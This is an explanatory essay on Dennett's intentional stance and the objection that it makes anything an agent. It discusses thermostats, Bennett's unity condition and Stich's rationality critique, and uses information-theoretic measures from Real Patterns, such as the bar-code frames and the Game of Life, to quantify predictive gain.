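# Does describing a system as an agent help predict it? Dennett's reply to the charge that anything counts as an agent

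## The charge that anything can be called an agent

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he based a theory of mind on this strategy. He argued that being a believer in the fullest sense is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and voluminously. The usual complaint about such definitions of belief or agency is that they count far too many things as believers or agents.

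Dennett raised this objection himself in an Oxford lecture, using the lectern in the room as his example. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all else to remain there. From the intentional stance, we would predict that it will stay put, and it does. If that accurate prediction is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then, as Dennett remarked, "anything at all is."

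### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the charge runs like this:

1. A system is an agent if someone can describe its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.
2. Someone can describe any behaviour whatever in those terms.
3. So everything is an agent.
4. A concept that excludes nothing is useless.

The definition in premise 1 is therefore useless. Step 3 is an extreme case of agency liberalism, in which a definition counts far too many systems as agents, from thermostats to furniture. Agency liberalism is usually raised as an objection to a definition.

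Researchers have held views close to premise 1. *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1994) surveyed how artificial intelligence used the word "agent" and reported that perhaps the most widely held view counted as an agent anything that "appears to be the subject of beliefs, desires, etc." Almost anything can appear that way to somebody. Dennett's 1971 wording was stricter, because it required that people be able to explain and predict the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. But they had to be able to do so only "at least sometimes", and the lectern easily meets that condition.

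The argument for premise 2 is that we can watch what any system does, then credit it with a desire to do exactly that and a belief that it is going about it the right way. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, wrote that "more or less anything can" be described with the intentional stance. They cited a doctoral thesis by Seel that gave consistent intentional descriptions of very simple automata. They also borrowed an illustration from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we flick it to tell it what we want. As Wooldridge and Jennings say, most adults would find this description absurd, but it is consistent with everything the switch does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, later proved a version of premise 2, that every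 system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of a goal and beliefs.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks. Every material object has mass, yet mass is a useful concept because objects have different amounts of it. If agency also came in amounts, a definition could assign the lectern little or no agency and still be useful. McGregor and colleagues have a related reason for not worrying about simple systems. They think it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, even if it lacks something that true agents have. But treating agency as a matter of degree requires an account of how to measure it.

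### Three ways to predict a chess computer

There are always other ways to describe a system besides the intentional one, and Dennett sorts the competing descriptions into three stances. His 1971 example was a chess-playing computer whose next move someone wants to predict.

The observer can take the physical stance and predict the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the input energies through every component until the machine printed its response. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a pointless and herculean labour. In practice, people keep the physical stance for breakdowns with simple causes, such as a machine that won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

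The design stance takes less work. An observer who knows the program can predict the reply by following its instructions, ignoring what the transistors are made of and assuming that nothing malfunctions. Similarly, almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett notes, however, that predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics.

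An observer who takes the intentional stance works out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has, and predicts that the machine will make it. This also assumes that the machine is designed well enough to find the rational move, so the prediction can fail in more ways. But Dennett judged that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human player's best hope of beating one was to treat it rather like an intelligent human opponent.

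People can take different stances towards the same computer without contradicting each other, so the stances do not sort machines into kinds. The computer's opponent in a game takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. This is why the charge has force. If taking the intentional stance is a free choice, it is not obvious what stops anyone from taking it towards a lectern.

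### Who counts a thermostat as an agent

Nobody wants to call a lectern an agent, but people disagree about thermostats. McGregor and colleagues cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, and Wooldridge and Jennings as researchers who count even simple feedback systems, such as thermostats or guided torpedoes, as agents. They also cite the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, who hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent but is not truly one.

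The case of Wooldridge and Jennings is less clear than that list suggests. Their 1995 survey settles on a narrower test, which counts a system as an agent if its simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. A thermostat would have trouble passing that test. Wooldridge makes the broader claim in his textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, where he writes that any control system can be viewed as an agent and gives the thermostat as his example. The thermostat senses the temperature and follows two rules: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is OK, turn it off. He reserves the word "intelligent" for systems that also take the initiative and deal with other agents. Another textbook chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, likewise offers an "all-encompassing view" of agents that begins with a simple thermostat. Dennett, too, is happy to say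 that the thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough, and he holds that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very large one.

Engineers can use the word "agent" loosely without much trouble, but a loose definition is a problem for anyone who wants to distinguish agents from other things, and tightening it has proved difficult. Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining agents by autonomous rational action and found that a transistor would qualify. They then considered a condition drawn from Shoham, that an agent be a "high-level" system that uses symbols and perhaps reasons explicitly. This condition excludes transistors and thermostats, but Wooldridge and Jennings dropped it because it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which managed impressive tasks without any such reasoning.

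Dretske excludes thermostats on the basis of their history. According to Butlin's account in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), an output is an action only if the system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, has learned to produce the output when in that state, and learned to do so partly because of the correlation. A bird that pecks at red pellets, finds them palatable and comes to peck at them selectively meets these conditions. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches the heating, but its makers built in that connection, so the thermostat didn't learn it. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, is also excluded because it didn't learn to change colour.

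Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should confer something that evolution or design cannot. Butlin sets that objection aside and raises a different one. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" to pictures of pandas in the way Dretske's conditions require, yet it does not pursue any goal. Butlin therefore adds the requirement that a system be able to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. If he is right, a definition can exclude thermostats and still count too many things as agents.

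The two sides also have a deeper disagreement about whether behaviour alone determines whether something is an agent. Two thermostats could behave identically under all conditions, even though one has factory settings and the other has learned its job. Dretske's criterion could classify only one of them as an agent, while a test based only on predicting behaviour must classify them the same way, and observing the thermostats can't show which approach is right.

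Biologists face the same charge over bacteria. Some see mind, or at least goal-directed activity, as continuous with life down to the single cell. They then have to explain why a bacterium that swims towards food is an agent when a thermostat is not, since both respond to their surroundings through feedback. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether the agency of organisms without a nervous system is real or only a useful fiction, and whether explanations that appeal to it reduce to ones that do not. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) describes a view on which agency is simply the ability to set proximal goals, such as "what action shall I take right now?", and to act to attain them. This seems right for a hare fleeing a fox, but to apply it to a bacterium we would still need to know when a thing sets itself a goal and when it merely behaves as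 if it had. McGregor and colleagues see a similar dispute in arguments over whether large language models are agents.

### Terms for measuring a prediction

Dennett disputes premise 1, the step from "we can describe it as an agent" to "it is an agent", but not premise 2. He thinks the description must add predictive power, and describing the lectern as an agent adds none. Researchers who have tried to measure how much predictive power such a description adds use a few terms from information theory, decision theory and statistics.

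A **bit** is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among eight equally likely possibilities takes 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough, and choosing among *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. If a chess position offers 32 legal moves, all equally likely as far as the observer knows, predicting the move takes 5 bits. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen moves have any merit. If the machine will play one of six such moves, each equally likely, predicting the move takes only about 2.6 bits, so treating the machine as a rational player reduces the information needed by about 2.4 bits.

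**Log loss** extends this to unequal probabilities. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 0.0145 bits for 0.99 and 6.6 bits for 0.01. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss for an event that was certain is 0, which quantifies premise 4. If everything is an agent, learning that a mouse is one provides 0 bits of information.

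A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history of inputs. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20°C and its switch sticks one time in a hundred, its policy is to heat with probability 0.99 when the latest reading is below 20°C and with probability 0.01 otherwise. A policy covers inputs that never arrive, so it contains more than any record of behaviour. McGregor and colleagues assume the observer knows the whole policy, but someone watching a real thermostat has only a record of its behaviour.

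**Description length** is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given that model. Suppose someone logs whether the heating is on or off each minute for 100 minutes and already has the temperature readings. A coin-toss model takes almost no bits to state and then 1 bit a minute, or 100 bits in all. Say that the thermostat's rule takes 20 bits to state. If the switch sticks once during the period, the log takes another 8.1 bits, for a total of about 28, far fewer than the coin-toss model needs. Over ten minutes without a fault, the rule would need 20.1 bits and the coin-toss model only 10. A correct model can therefore give a longer description than a coin toss until enough data has been recorded.

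A **utility function** represents a goal formally by assigning numerical scores to outcomes. Suppose a warm minute scores 1 and a cold one 0. If heating produces a warm minute with probability 0.9, and leaving the heating off does so with probability 0.3, the expected scores are 0.9 and 0.3, and an observer who ascribes this goal to the thermostat predicts that it will heat. If using fuel subtracts 0.7 from the score for heating, that score drops to 0.2, and the observer predicts that the thermostat will leave the heating off. A utility function and beliefs about what actions lead to thus together determine a policy, and Wooldridge's two rules state a policy directly.

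A **prior** is the weight a predictor gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. An observer might start with a weight of 1/4 on the hypothesis that a device pursues a certain goal and 3/4 on the hypothesis that it follows a fixed rule. The device then does something that had probability 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.1 under the rule. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.225 and 0.075, a ratio of three to one, so the goal hypothesis now has a weight of 3/4 and the rule 1/4. The formula for log loss also converts priors into bits. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/8 takes 3 bits to state and one with a prior of 1/1024 takes 10, so a predictor who gives elaborate goals low priors is in effect penalizing them for the length of their descriptions.

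## Dennett's reply: the description must add predictive power

Dennett replies that treating the lectern as a rational agent gives us no predictive power that we lacked before, because we already knew that it would do nothing. He also objects that we chose its beliefs and desires to fit what we knew, in "a quite unprincipled way."

Log loss makes the first complaint precise. If someone assigns a probability of 0.999 to the lectern still being there in an hour, and it is, they lose 0.0014 bits. No further description of the lectern can reduce this loss by more than that.

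The second complaint is that we ascribe beliefs to the lectern only after seeing what it does. If it had been on wheels and had rolled to the door, we could have said that it took the doorway for the centre of the civilised world. An ascription that we would change to suit any outcome rules nothing out. By contrast, the mouse in Dennett's 1971 paper can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, and we expect it to head for the cheese without knowing anything about maze experiments or the mouse's training. We can say what the mouse believes and wants before it moves, because we can see what is in front of it and we know what mice need.

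Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires in advance. The observer assumes that the system believes the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. The observer also assumes that it has the desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival, food and the absence of pain. Attributing a false belief requires a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he seems to see one. A lectern has no such history that could lead it to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world.

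### Success as the definition

Dennett calls anything that passes his test for being a believer an "intentional system", which he defines as "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The test also covers particular beliefs. An intentional system believes that the boiler is on if and only if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that belief.

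Dennett does not say how reliable or how voluminous the predictions must be. "Reliably" presumably means that they usually come true, and "voluminously" that there are many of them. The prediction about the lectern is as reliable as any could be, but it is the only one, so the lectern would also have trouble meeting the "voluminously" condition, although Dennett does not make this argument.

Dennett uses astrology to show that a definition of this kind can still exclude things. Suppose we call people astrological systems if astrology predicts their behaviour. Anyone can cast a horoscope for anyone else, but as far as we know there are no astrological systems, because the method doesn't work. Similarly, we can take the intentional stance towards a lectern, but doing so doesn't improve our predictions of what it will do. Dennett writes that we are free to adopt the stance, but that the facts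 about its success or failure are "perfectly objective."

Dennett intends this as an alternative to two familiar views of belief. On the first, believing there is milk in the fridge is like having a particular virus, an internal fact that could be settled by examining your brain. On the second, it is more like having style, which depends on who is judging and what interests them. Dennett thinks belief is objective, but that we can detect it only by using the strategy and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy predicts.

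Dennett's definition requires only that the intentional strategy predict successfully, but he excludes the lectern because the strategy adds no predictive power there. How much it adds depends on what we could have predicted without it. Dennett says that with people, animals and computers the intentional strategy is often the only practical one, and he sees the obvious objection that this is a fact about our own limitations. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat learns nothing from calling it a believer, while somebody with no mechanical aptitude finds the idea handy. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable if the thermostat were therefore a believer for one of them and not for the other. He answers that an observer clever enough to do without the stance, even a Martian physicist who could predict us particle by particle, would still miss a pattern that is really there. Whether or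 not he is right, the gain cannot simply be a gain over whatever the observer happens to know, so anyone who wants to measure it has to say which rival description they are comparing against.

### Clams, apple trees and lightning

Dennett claims that the strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. Trappers rely on it when they think about what an animal knows, what it likes and what it will try to avoid. He extends the claim to birds, fish, reptiles, insects and spiders, and then to some much less likely cases:

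- A clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed.
- In a place with late spring storms, you should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come.
- An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. To protect an underground water pump, you make a better path more obvious to the lightning.

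Dennett admits that this is a motley collection that includes metaphors and even frauds. But he refuses to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it convenient to treat as if they did, because he thinks the task would either never end or have to be ended by an arbitrary decision. Even where we are surest that the strategy works for the wrong reasons, he says, it still works "at least a little bit", and that distinguishes these things from those on which it never works.

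Describing the three cases as agents is more useful than describing the lectern as one. The electrician could tell before a storm where a strike was likely to go, and Dennett could protect his pump. It is much less clear that these descriptions predict better than a plain rule. "Lightning tends to take the path that conducts best" leads to the same precautions for the pump, without supposing that lightning wants anything or can be tricked. "Shuts when disturbed, reopens after a while" may cover most of what a clam does, and a rule about accumulated warmth may cover the apple tree. In 1971 Dennett had said to expect the stance to be useful when we have reason to think that a thing's design is optimal and doubt that we can predict it in either of the other ways. Clams and apple trees have some claim to good design because of natural selection, but lightning has none, and a simpler kind of prediction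 looks practical enough for all three.

So they barely qualify as agents if the test is whether the strategy works at all, and they probably don't qualify if the test is whether it works better than a simple alternative. Dennett can accept this because he doesn't think there is a point at which real belief begins. He defends that view by imagining a thermostat that gradually gains senses and tasks.

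### What the stance leaves open

Even where the strategy works well, it rarely predicts exactly what will happen. In chess it singles out one move only when that move is forced. Otherwise it leaves the half-dozen or so moves that have some merit. This saves about 2.4 bits a move, or nearly 100 bits over 40 such moves, but to reduce the remaining uncertainty the observer needs other information, such as how the program evaluates positions or which openings it favours.

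Away from the chessboard, the predictions are coarser. Nobody can use the strategy to predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against the party. Dennett regards this coarseness as a source of strength, because a prediction that doesn't depend on how people carry out an action can be the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like it has ever happened, we can predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and relieve him of his duties pending investigations, that a news conference would follow, and that journalists would write stories, editors would comment on them and readers would write in. Dennett doubts that any practical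 extension of physics or biology could predict such a chain of events.

The 1971 paper has a smaller example that makes the rival description explicit. The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to find laws connecting stimuli with responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. In the example, he has trained a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food, and someone then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the law is about bodily movements, the mouse should take its four steps and jab its nose into empty air. We expect it to take a fifth step, because we expect it to press the bar, whatever movements that takes.

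Skinner's followers might restate the law in terms of effects and say that the animal has learned to get the bar down. Dennett replies by imagining a man they have trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures. They then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than it is. If he had learned to bring about an effect in the world, namely the choice of the longer line, the illusion would not fool him. We expect that it will, so we are really predicting that he will choose the line he *believes* to be longer. Both cases are thought experiments, but probably nobody would dispute Dennett's prediction in either, and in both the intentional description predicts better than a specific rival.

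### Bennett's unity condition

The mouse that takes a fifth step suggests a sharper criterion. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993), a philosopher who placed himself in Dennett's camp, urged Dennett to adopt it as official doctrine. Chemical explanations of behaviour go deeper than explanations by beliefs and desires and can be more precise, so Bennett asked what could justify appealing to beliefs and desires at all. One excuse is that we don't know the chemistry, and Dennett sometimes relies on it. But Bennett complains that Dennett more often writes as though we need no justification for looking at a thing however we like, which lets thermostats count as agents.

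Bennett's own justification is that an intentional description brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Chemistry might explain each episode separately, but no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. He holds that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify episodes in this way, and he calls this the unity condition.

Dennett illustrates this requirement with an animal that lives in water. Whenever it detects a trace of chemical C, it waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth. We could say that it wants food and thinks waving will get it some, but this adds nothing to the simpler description that one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, which already covers the facts.

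An animal may get its food in many ways. Sometimes a smell sets it off and sometimes a sound, and it may run, swim, climb or kill. The situations in which it acts share no sensory stimulus, but in each of them the animal can do something that will bring it food. Its movements also have no common pattern, except that they get it food. We can't state this regularity without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to say that the animal does these things because it thinks they will get it food.

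This first version works only for an animal that never makes mistakes, and Bennett regards the possibility of error as essential to belief. In his amended version, the animal acts in situations that, given its senses, are relevantly similar to ones where it could get food, and it moves in a way that would probably bring it food if it were in one of those. An animal that catches flies may then snap at a piece of bark blowing past. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have correctly thought that it was getting something small and dark. To decide between these, Bennett would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and made a mistake.

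A description could unify everything an animal has done so far and still not help us predict what it will do next. Suppose we have watched the animal run, swim and climb for its food, and now the food is underground. We cannot tell from a list of the stimuli and movements we have seen whether it will dig. Bennett thinks we have reason to expect digging if the animal's ancestors kept their various mechanisms because these made them good at getting food, or if the animal learns from experience which movements bring food. Either would make it more than a coincidence that so many different mechanisms lead to the same result. We can then make predictions like "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which is the kind of extra predictive power Dennett asked for.

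Bennett grants that a thermostat has the outline of an agent. If it turns the heating on at noon, we can say that it noticed the room was colder than 65 degrees, was aiming for 65 and expected the heating to get it there. He ranks it above a vending machine, which does nothing to bring about any goal we could plausibly give it. But like the animal with the tentacles, the thermostat has a single mechanism linking one kind of input to one kind of output, so citing a goal unifies nothing that the mechanism doesn't already unify. Lightning seems to be excluded for the same reason. The thermostat isn't excluded for being an artefact, so a machine whose behaviour was varied enough could count as an agent.

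Under this condition, agency is a matter of degree, because a goal may unify many very different episodes or only a few similar ones. Bennett adds that with any matter of degree, some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale."

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that he had no quarrel with the details of the food example. He thought it was already covered by his own two constraints, which are to assume that the system is rational and not to ascribe more than the facts require. But he denied that the unity condition could separate real intentional systems from approximate ones. When one theorist proposes a unifying concept, another will call it "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning a list of simple reflexes joined by "or". A sceptic could describe the versatile animal as having fifty reflexes, such as climbing at one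 smell and digging at another. Dennett sees only differences of degree between habit-bound engineers and brilliant ones. No system, human or otherwise, always responds to what is appropriate.

The sceptic's list is a good rival description, but it is much longer than "it does what will get it food", and it gives no prediction for the fifty-first case. The unity condition seems to tell us when a goal does better than a list, which fits what Dennett had said about predictive power. Their thermostat needs a list of one or two items, their versatile animal needs a very long one, and a clam lies somewhere in between. Neither philosopher says how long the list must be before the goal is worth mentioning.

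### People who reason badly

Beliefs and desires yield a prediction only if we assume that the system is rational. This is awkward because people, who are supposed to be the clearest examples of believers, often reason badly. Stich (2011) made this his main objection to Dennett in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from some thirty years earlier.

Stich imagines buying a drink at a lemonade stand from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little in change. Anyone would suppose that the boy isn't yet very good at sums. But if we insist that he is rational, we have to suppose instead that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is trying to cheat. Similarly, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. We often explain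 behaviour by beliefs in this way, but such explanations make no sense for an ideally rational system, which would believe everything that follows from its other beliefs. Desires cause similar trouble. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the chocolate bar, though it is hard to say that he *ought* to want it. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* reports that a growing group of experimental psychologists had by then begun to study human reasoning and had found many failures of rationality.

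We can express the objection in bits. Suppose the boy gives the right change four times out of five. A forecaster who assumes he is perfectly rational and honest, and so gives the right change a probability of 0.99, loses 1.34 bits per sale on average. That is worse than chance, since a forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.5 loses only 1 bit. A forecaster who knows how often the boy goes wrong, and so gives it a probability of 0.8, loses 0.72 bits.

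In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett (1981) replied to Stich that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require, much as a chess player thinks less of a program after seeing it blunder. When a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or a goal we misjudged, and only then question the person's reasoning. If a creature follows a rule of logic on some subjects but not on others, we can replace the general rule with a separate one for each subject where it holds. Dennett concedes that each such repair makes prediction more cumbersome. If we make enough of them, we have dropped the assumption of rationality altogether and are predicting from the design stance.

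Stich thinks that Dennett wavers between two positions in this answer. One is a hard line, which keeps the ideal of rationality and holds that no intentional description is coherent where reasoning breaks down. Stich thinks this is simply false, because we can coherently describe a man as having miscalculated his bank balance. He also doesn't think that evolution can close the gap by making us nearly rational. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, and these need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but those beliefs may make it safer.

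The soft line is to allow a range of imperfect intentional stances that assume limited memory or reasoning, and to observe which one best predicts a given person or species. Stich much prefers this, but Dennett had misgivings. He once compared fixing a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that makes a game legal if it contains at most *k* illegal moves. In a later paper that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that we all correct our predictions using what we have learned about people's behavior, but he insists that this knowledge is added to a framework about what it would be rational to do.

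Stich would drop the ideal and have us compare other people with ourselves. We know what it is like to add up wrongly, so we easily understand the boy's mistake. Stich contrasts him with Otto, who has memorised the instruction to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto sees the light flash, remembers the instruction and is paying attention, but it never occurs to him to order the evacuation. We would not believe that story and would look for a hidden motive. Dennett's advice to suspect the beliefs and goals before the reasoning therefore works well for Otto, but it works poorly for the boy because he may simply have added up wrongly.

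The objection is strong against any definition that requires ideal rationality, but much weaker against the requirement that a description improve prediction. Stich's own account of the boy is still intentional. The boy wants to sell lemonade, believes that he owes his customer some change and tries to hand it over. Without all that, we would have no reason to expect coins rather than gravel. Dennett and Stich still disagree about which stance the correction comes from. Dennett allows that a chess player may say, "You watch! He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen", but he regards this as a loose generalisation that would become a design-stance or physical-stance prediction if anyone made it rigorous. On that view, the improvement from 1.34 bits to 0.72 comes from knowing something about the boy's design, whereas for Stich it comes from ordinary talk about beliefs. Two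 people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much the intentional description contributed.

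## Real patterns: predictive gain as compression

We can compare how much rival descriptions contribute by counting the bits each one saves, a measure Dennett (1991) supplied in *Real Patterns*. He was answering philosophers who asked whether beliefs exist or are only a convenient fiction, and he proposed that they are real in the way that a pattern in data is real. By his test, data contains a pattern if some description of it takes fewer bits than the full item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

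### The bar-code frames

Dennett's example is a set of six small printed pictures, which he calls frames A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars. It also added noise by giving some dots the wrong colour at random. The noise ratios are 25% for frames A and C, 10% for B, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F, according to the reprint of the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008). The bars are almost perfect in D and invisible in F.

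Suppose we want to send someone one of these frames. We can state the colour of each dot in turn, which Dennett calls sending the bit map. This takes 900 bits for any frame, even pure static. Or we can send the message "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white" and then a list of the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. Frame D has about 9 exceptions, so the list takes only 88 bits. But frame A has about 225, so listing them would take about 2,200 bits, far more than the bit map.

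A better code can compress frame A after all. A dot in frame A has the wrong colour with probability 0.25, so by the formula for log loss each wrong dot should take 2 bits and each right one 0.415 bits. The total is 225 × 2 + 675 × 0.415, or about 730 bits, which is 0.811 bits a dot. No code can use a fraction of a bit for a single dot, but one that encodes many dots together can come very close to this total. Dennett lists exceptions one by one in his example, but he adds that there are bound to be other descriptions, some of them more efficient.

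| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits with an efficient code | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 88 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 883 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,208 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 2,915 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 4,416 | 900 | 0 |

These figures leave out the bits needed to state the pattern. If that takes 30 bits, the saving for frame E falls to 47 bits, and the description of frame F is 30 bits longer than the bit map. So by Dennett's test, frame F contains no bar code, even though the same program printed it. He accepts this because he thinks we should take seriously the air of contradiction in the phrase "indiscernible pattern".

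Ordinary image files behave in the same way. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six versions of a checkerboard that the philosopher Tyler Millhouse made with increasing amounts of noise. Each takes up 65 KB uncompressed. Compression reduces the cleanest to 1 KB and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, but it doesn't shrink the noisiest at all.

We should count a description as short only if its language could have described other data as well. Otherwise we could send a frame by sending just its name, and choosing among six letters takes only 2.6 bits. The letter F is useful only to someone who already has a copy of the six frames, so Dennett requires in a footnote that the name belong to an entirely general system. A system that could name every possible frame of 900 dots would need 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and picking one of those takes 900 bits, the same as the bit map.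 Dennett made a similar complaint about the lectern, whose beliefs we made up to fit the one thing we already knew it would do.

A pattern can be real without being visible to us. If we split the dots of frame B into groups of four and write each group as a single hexadecimal digit, the result looks random because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. But the data are the same and can be compressed just as much. We can prove that there is a pattern by producing a shorter description, but it is much harder to show that there is none. Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that the length of the shortest program that outputs some data, called the data's Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable. No general procedure will therefore tell us that we have found the shortest description.

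### Betting on the next dot

The bits a pattern saves also measure how much it improves prediction. Suppose a forecaster predicts the dots of frame A one at a time. If she gives each colour a probability of 0.5, she loses 1 bit per dot. If she instead gives 0.75 to the colour that fits the bar code, she loses 0.811 bits per dot on average. The difference of 0.189 bits per dot comes to 170 bits over 900 dots, which is the saving in the table. To make the second forecast, she needs to know how often dots depart from the bar code, but not which ones. Dennett says that for many purposes we care only about that rate. A and C then count as the same pattern, "bar code with 25% noise", although they differ in many individual dots.

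Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who make such bets on data like frame E. Jones uses the bar code and allows for being wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in the dots that Jones dismisses as noise, and his more complicated pattern is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. He adds that Brown has to work hard, while a simpler system lets Jones place more bets and perhaps get richer.

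We can settle part of this argument by comparing description lengths. Jones's description is wrong 33% of the time and needs about 0.915 bits per dot to correct its errors. Brown's needs 0.286, or about 566 fewer bits over 900 dots. His description is therefore shorter overall if his extra rules take 300 bits to state, but longer if they take 600. As with the thermostat's rule, more data would favour Brown.

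But description length doesn't measure the time Brown spends calculating, which was Jones's main point. Dennett treats the choice between Jones's and Brown's approaches as a practical one that depends on how quickly we can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous our mistakes would be and how much effort we can spare. Engineers make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics rather than Einstein's for everyday work.

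### A chess player made of dots

Dennett then moves from static pictures to a world that changes over time, the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, and in all other cases it will be off. These rules are the entire physics of this world, and anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can use them to predict every later state without error.

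Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. Dennett compares talk of gliders and eaters to the design stance. Such talk lets us predict what will happen without working through every cell, but only if no stray debris gets in the way.

These objects can serve as the parts of a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would have to be three kilometres across. Dennett asks us to imagine such a computer playing chess against itself.

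Someone who came across this grid without any explanation would probably learn nothing by looking at it. If they guessed that it was a computer, they could ignore the gliders and follow its symbols and machine states. If they guessed that it was playing chess, and had a scheme for matching configurations of cells to chess moves, they could work out White's best move and predict that the glider stream representing it would appear next. The prediction could still fail if the program plays badly or if debris breaks the machine before the game is over.

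Dennett calls the scale of compression here "stupendous". We can work out a good chess move in our heads instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. He adds that the compression is just as great in our own world. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them, but it is hopeless to predict this by tracing photons to the eye and neurotransmitters along the nerves.

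### What the intentional stance saves

"Compression" here means something different from what it meant in the bar-code example. Suppose the grid has 3 trillion cells and we follow it for 300,000 ticks. A full list of its history would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ bits. But the rule takes only a few lines and the starting grid at most 3 × 10¹² bits, and together they generate the whole history exactly. This description is about 300,000 times shorter than the list, without any mention of chess. Knowing that the machine plays chess might help someone describe the starting grid more briefly, because the grid has to contain a chess program. But it can't improve predictions for anyone who already has the rule and the starting grid, because their predictions are already perfect.

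The intentional stance reduces both the computation and the information we need to predict the next move. Predicting it from the physics may take 10¹⁸ cell updates, while a chess player can make a decent guess in seconds. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so we can describe a chess position in fewer than 240 bits, plus a few details such as whose turn it is. Describing the grid may take trillions of bits.

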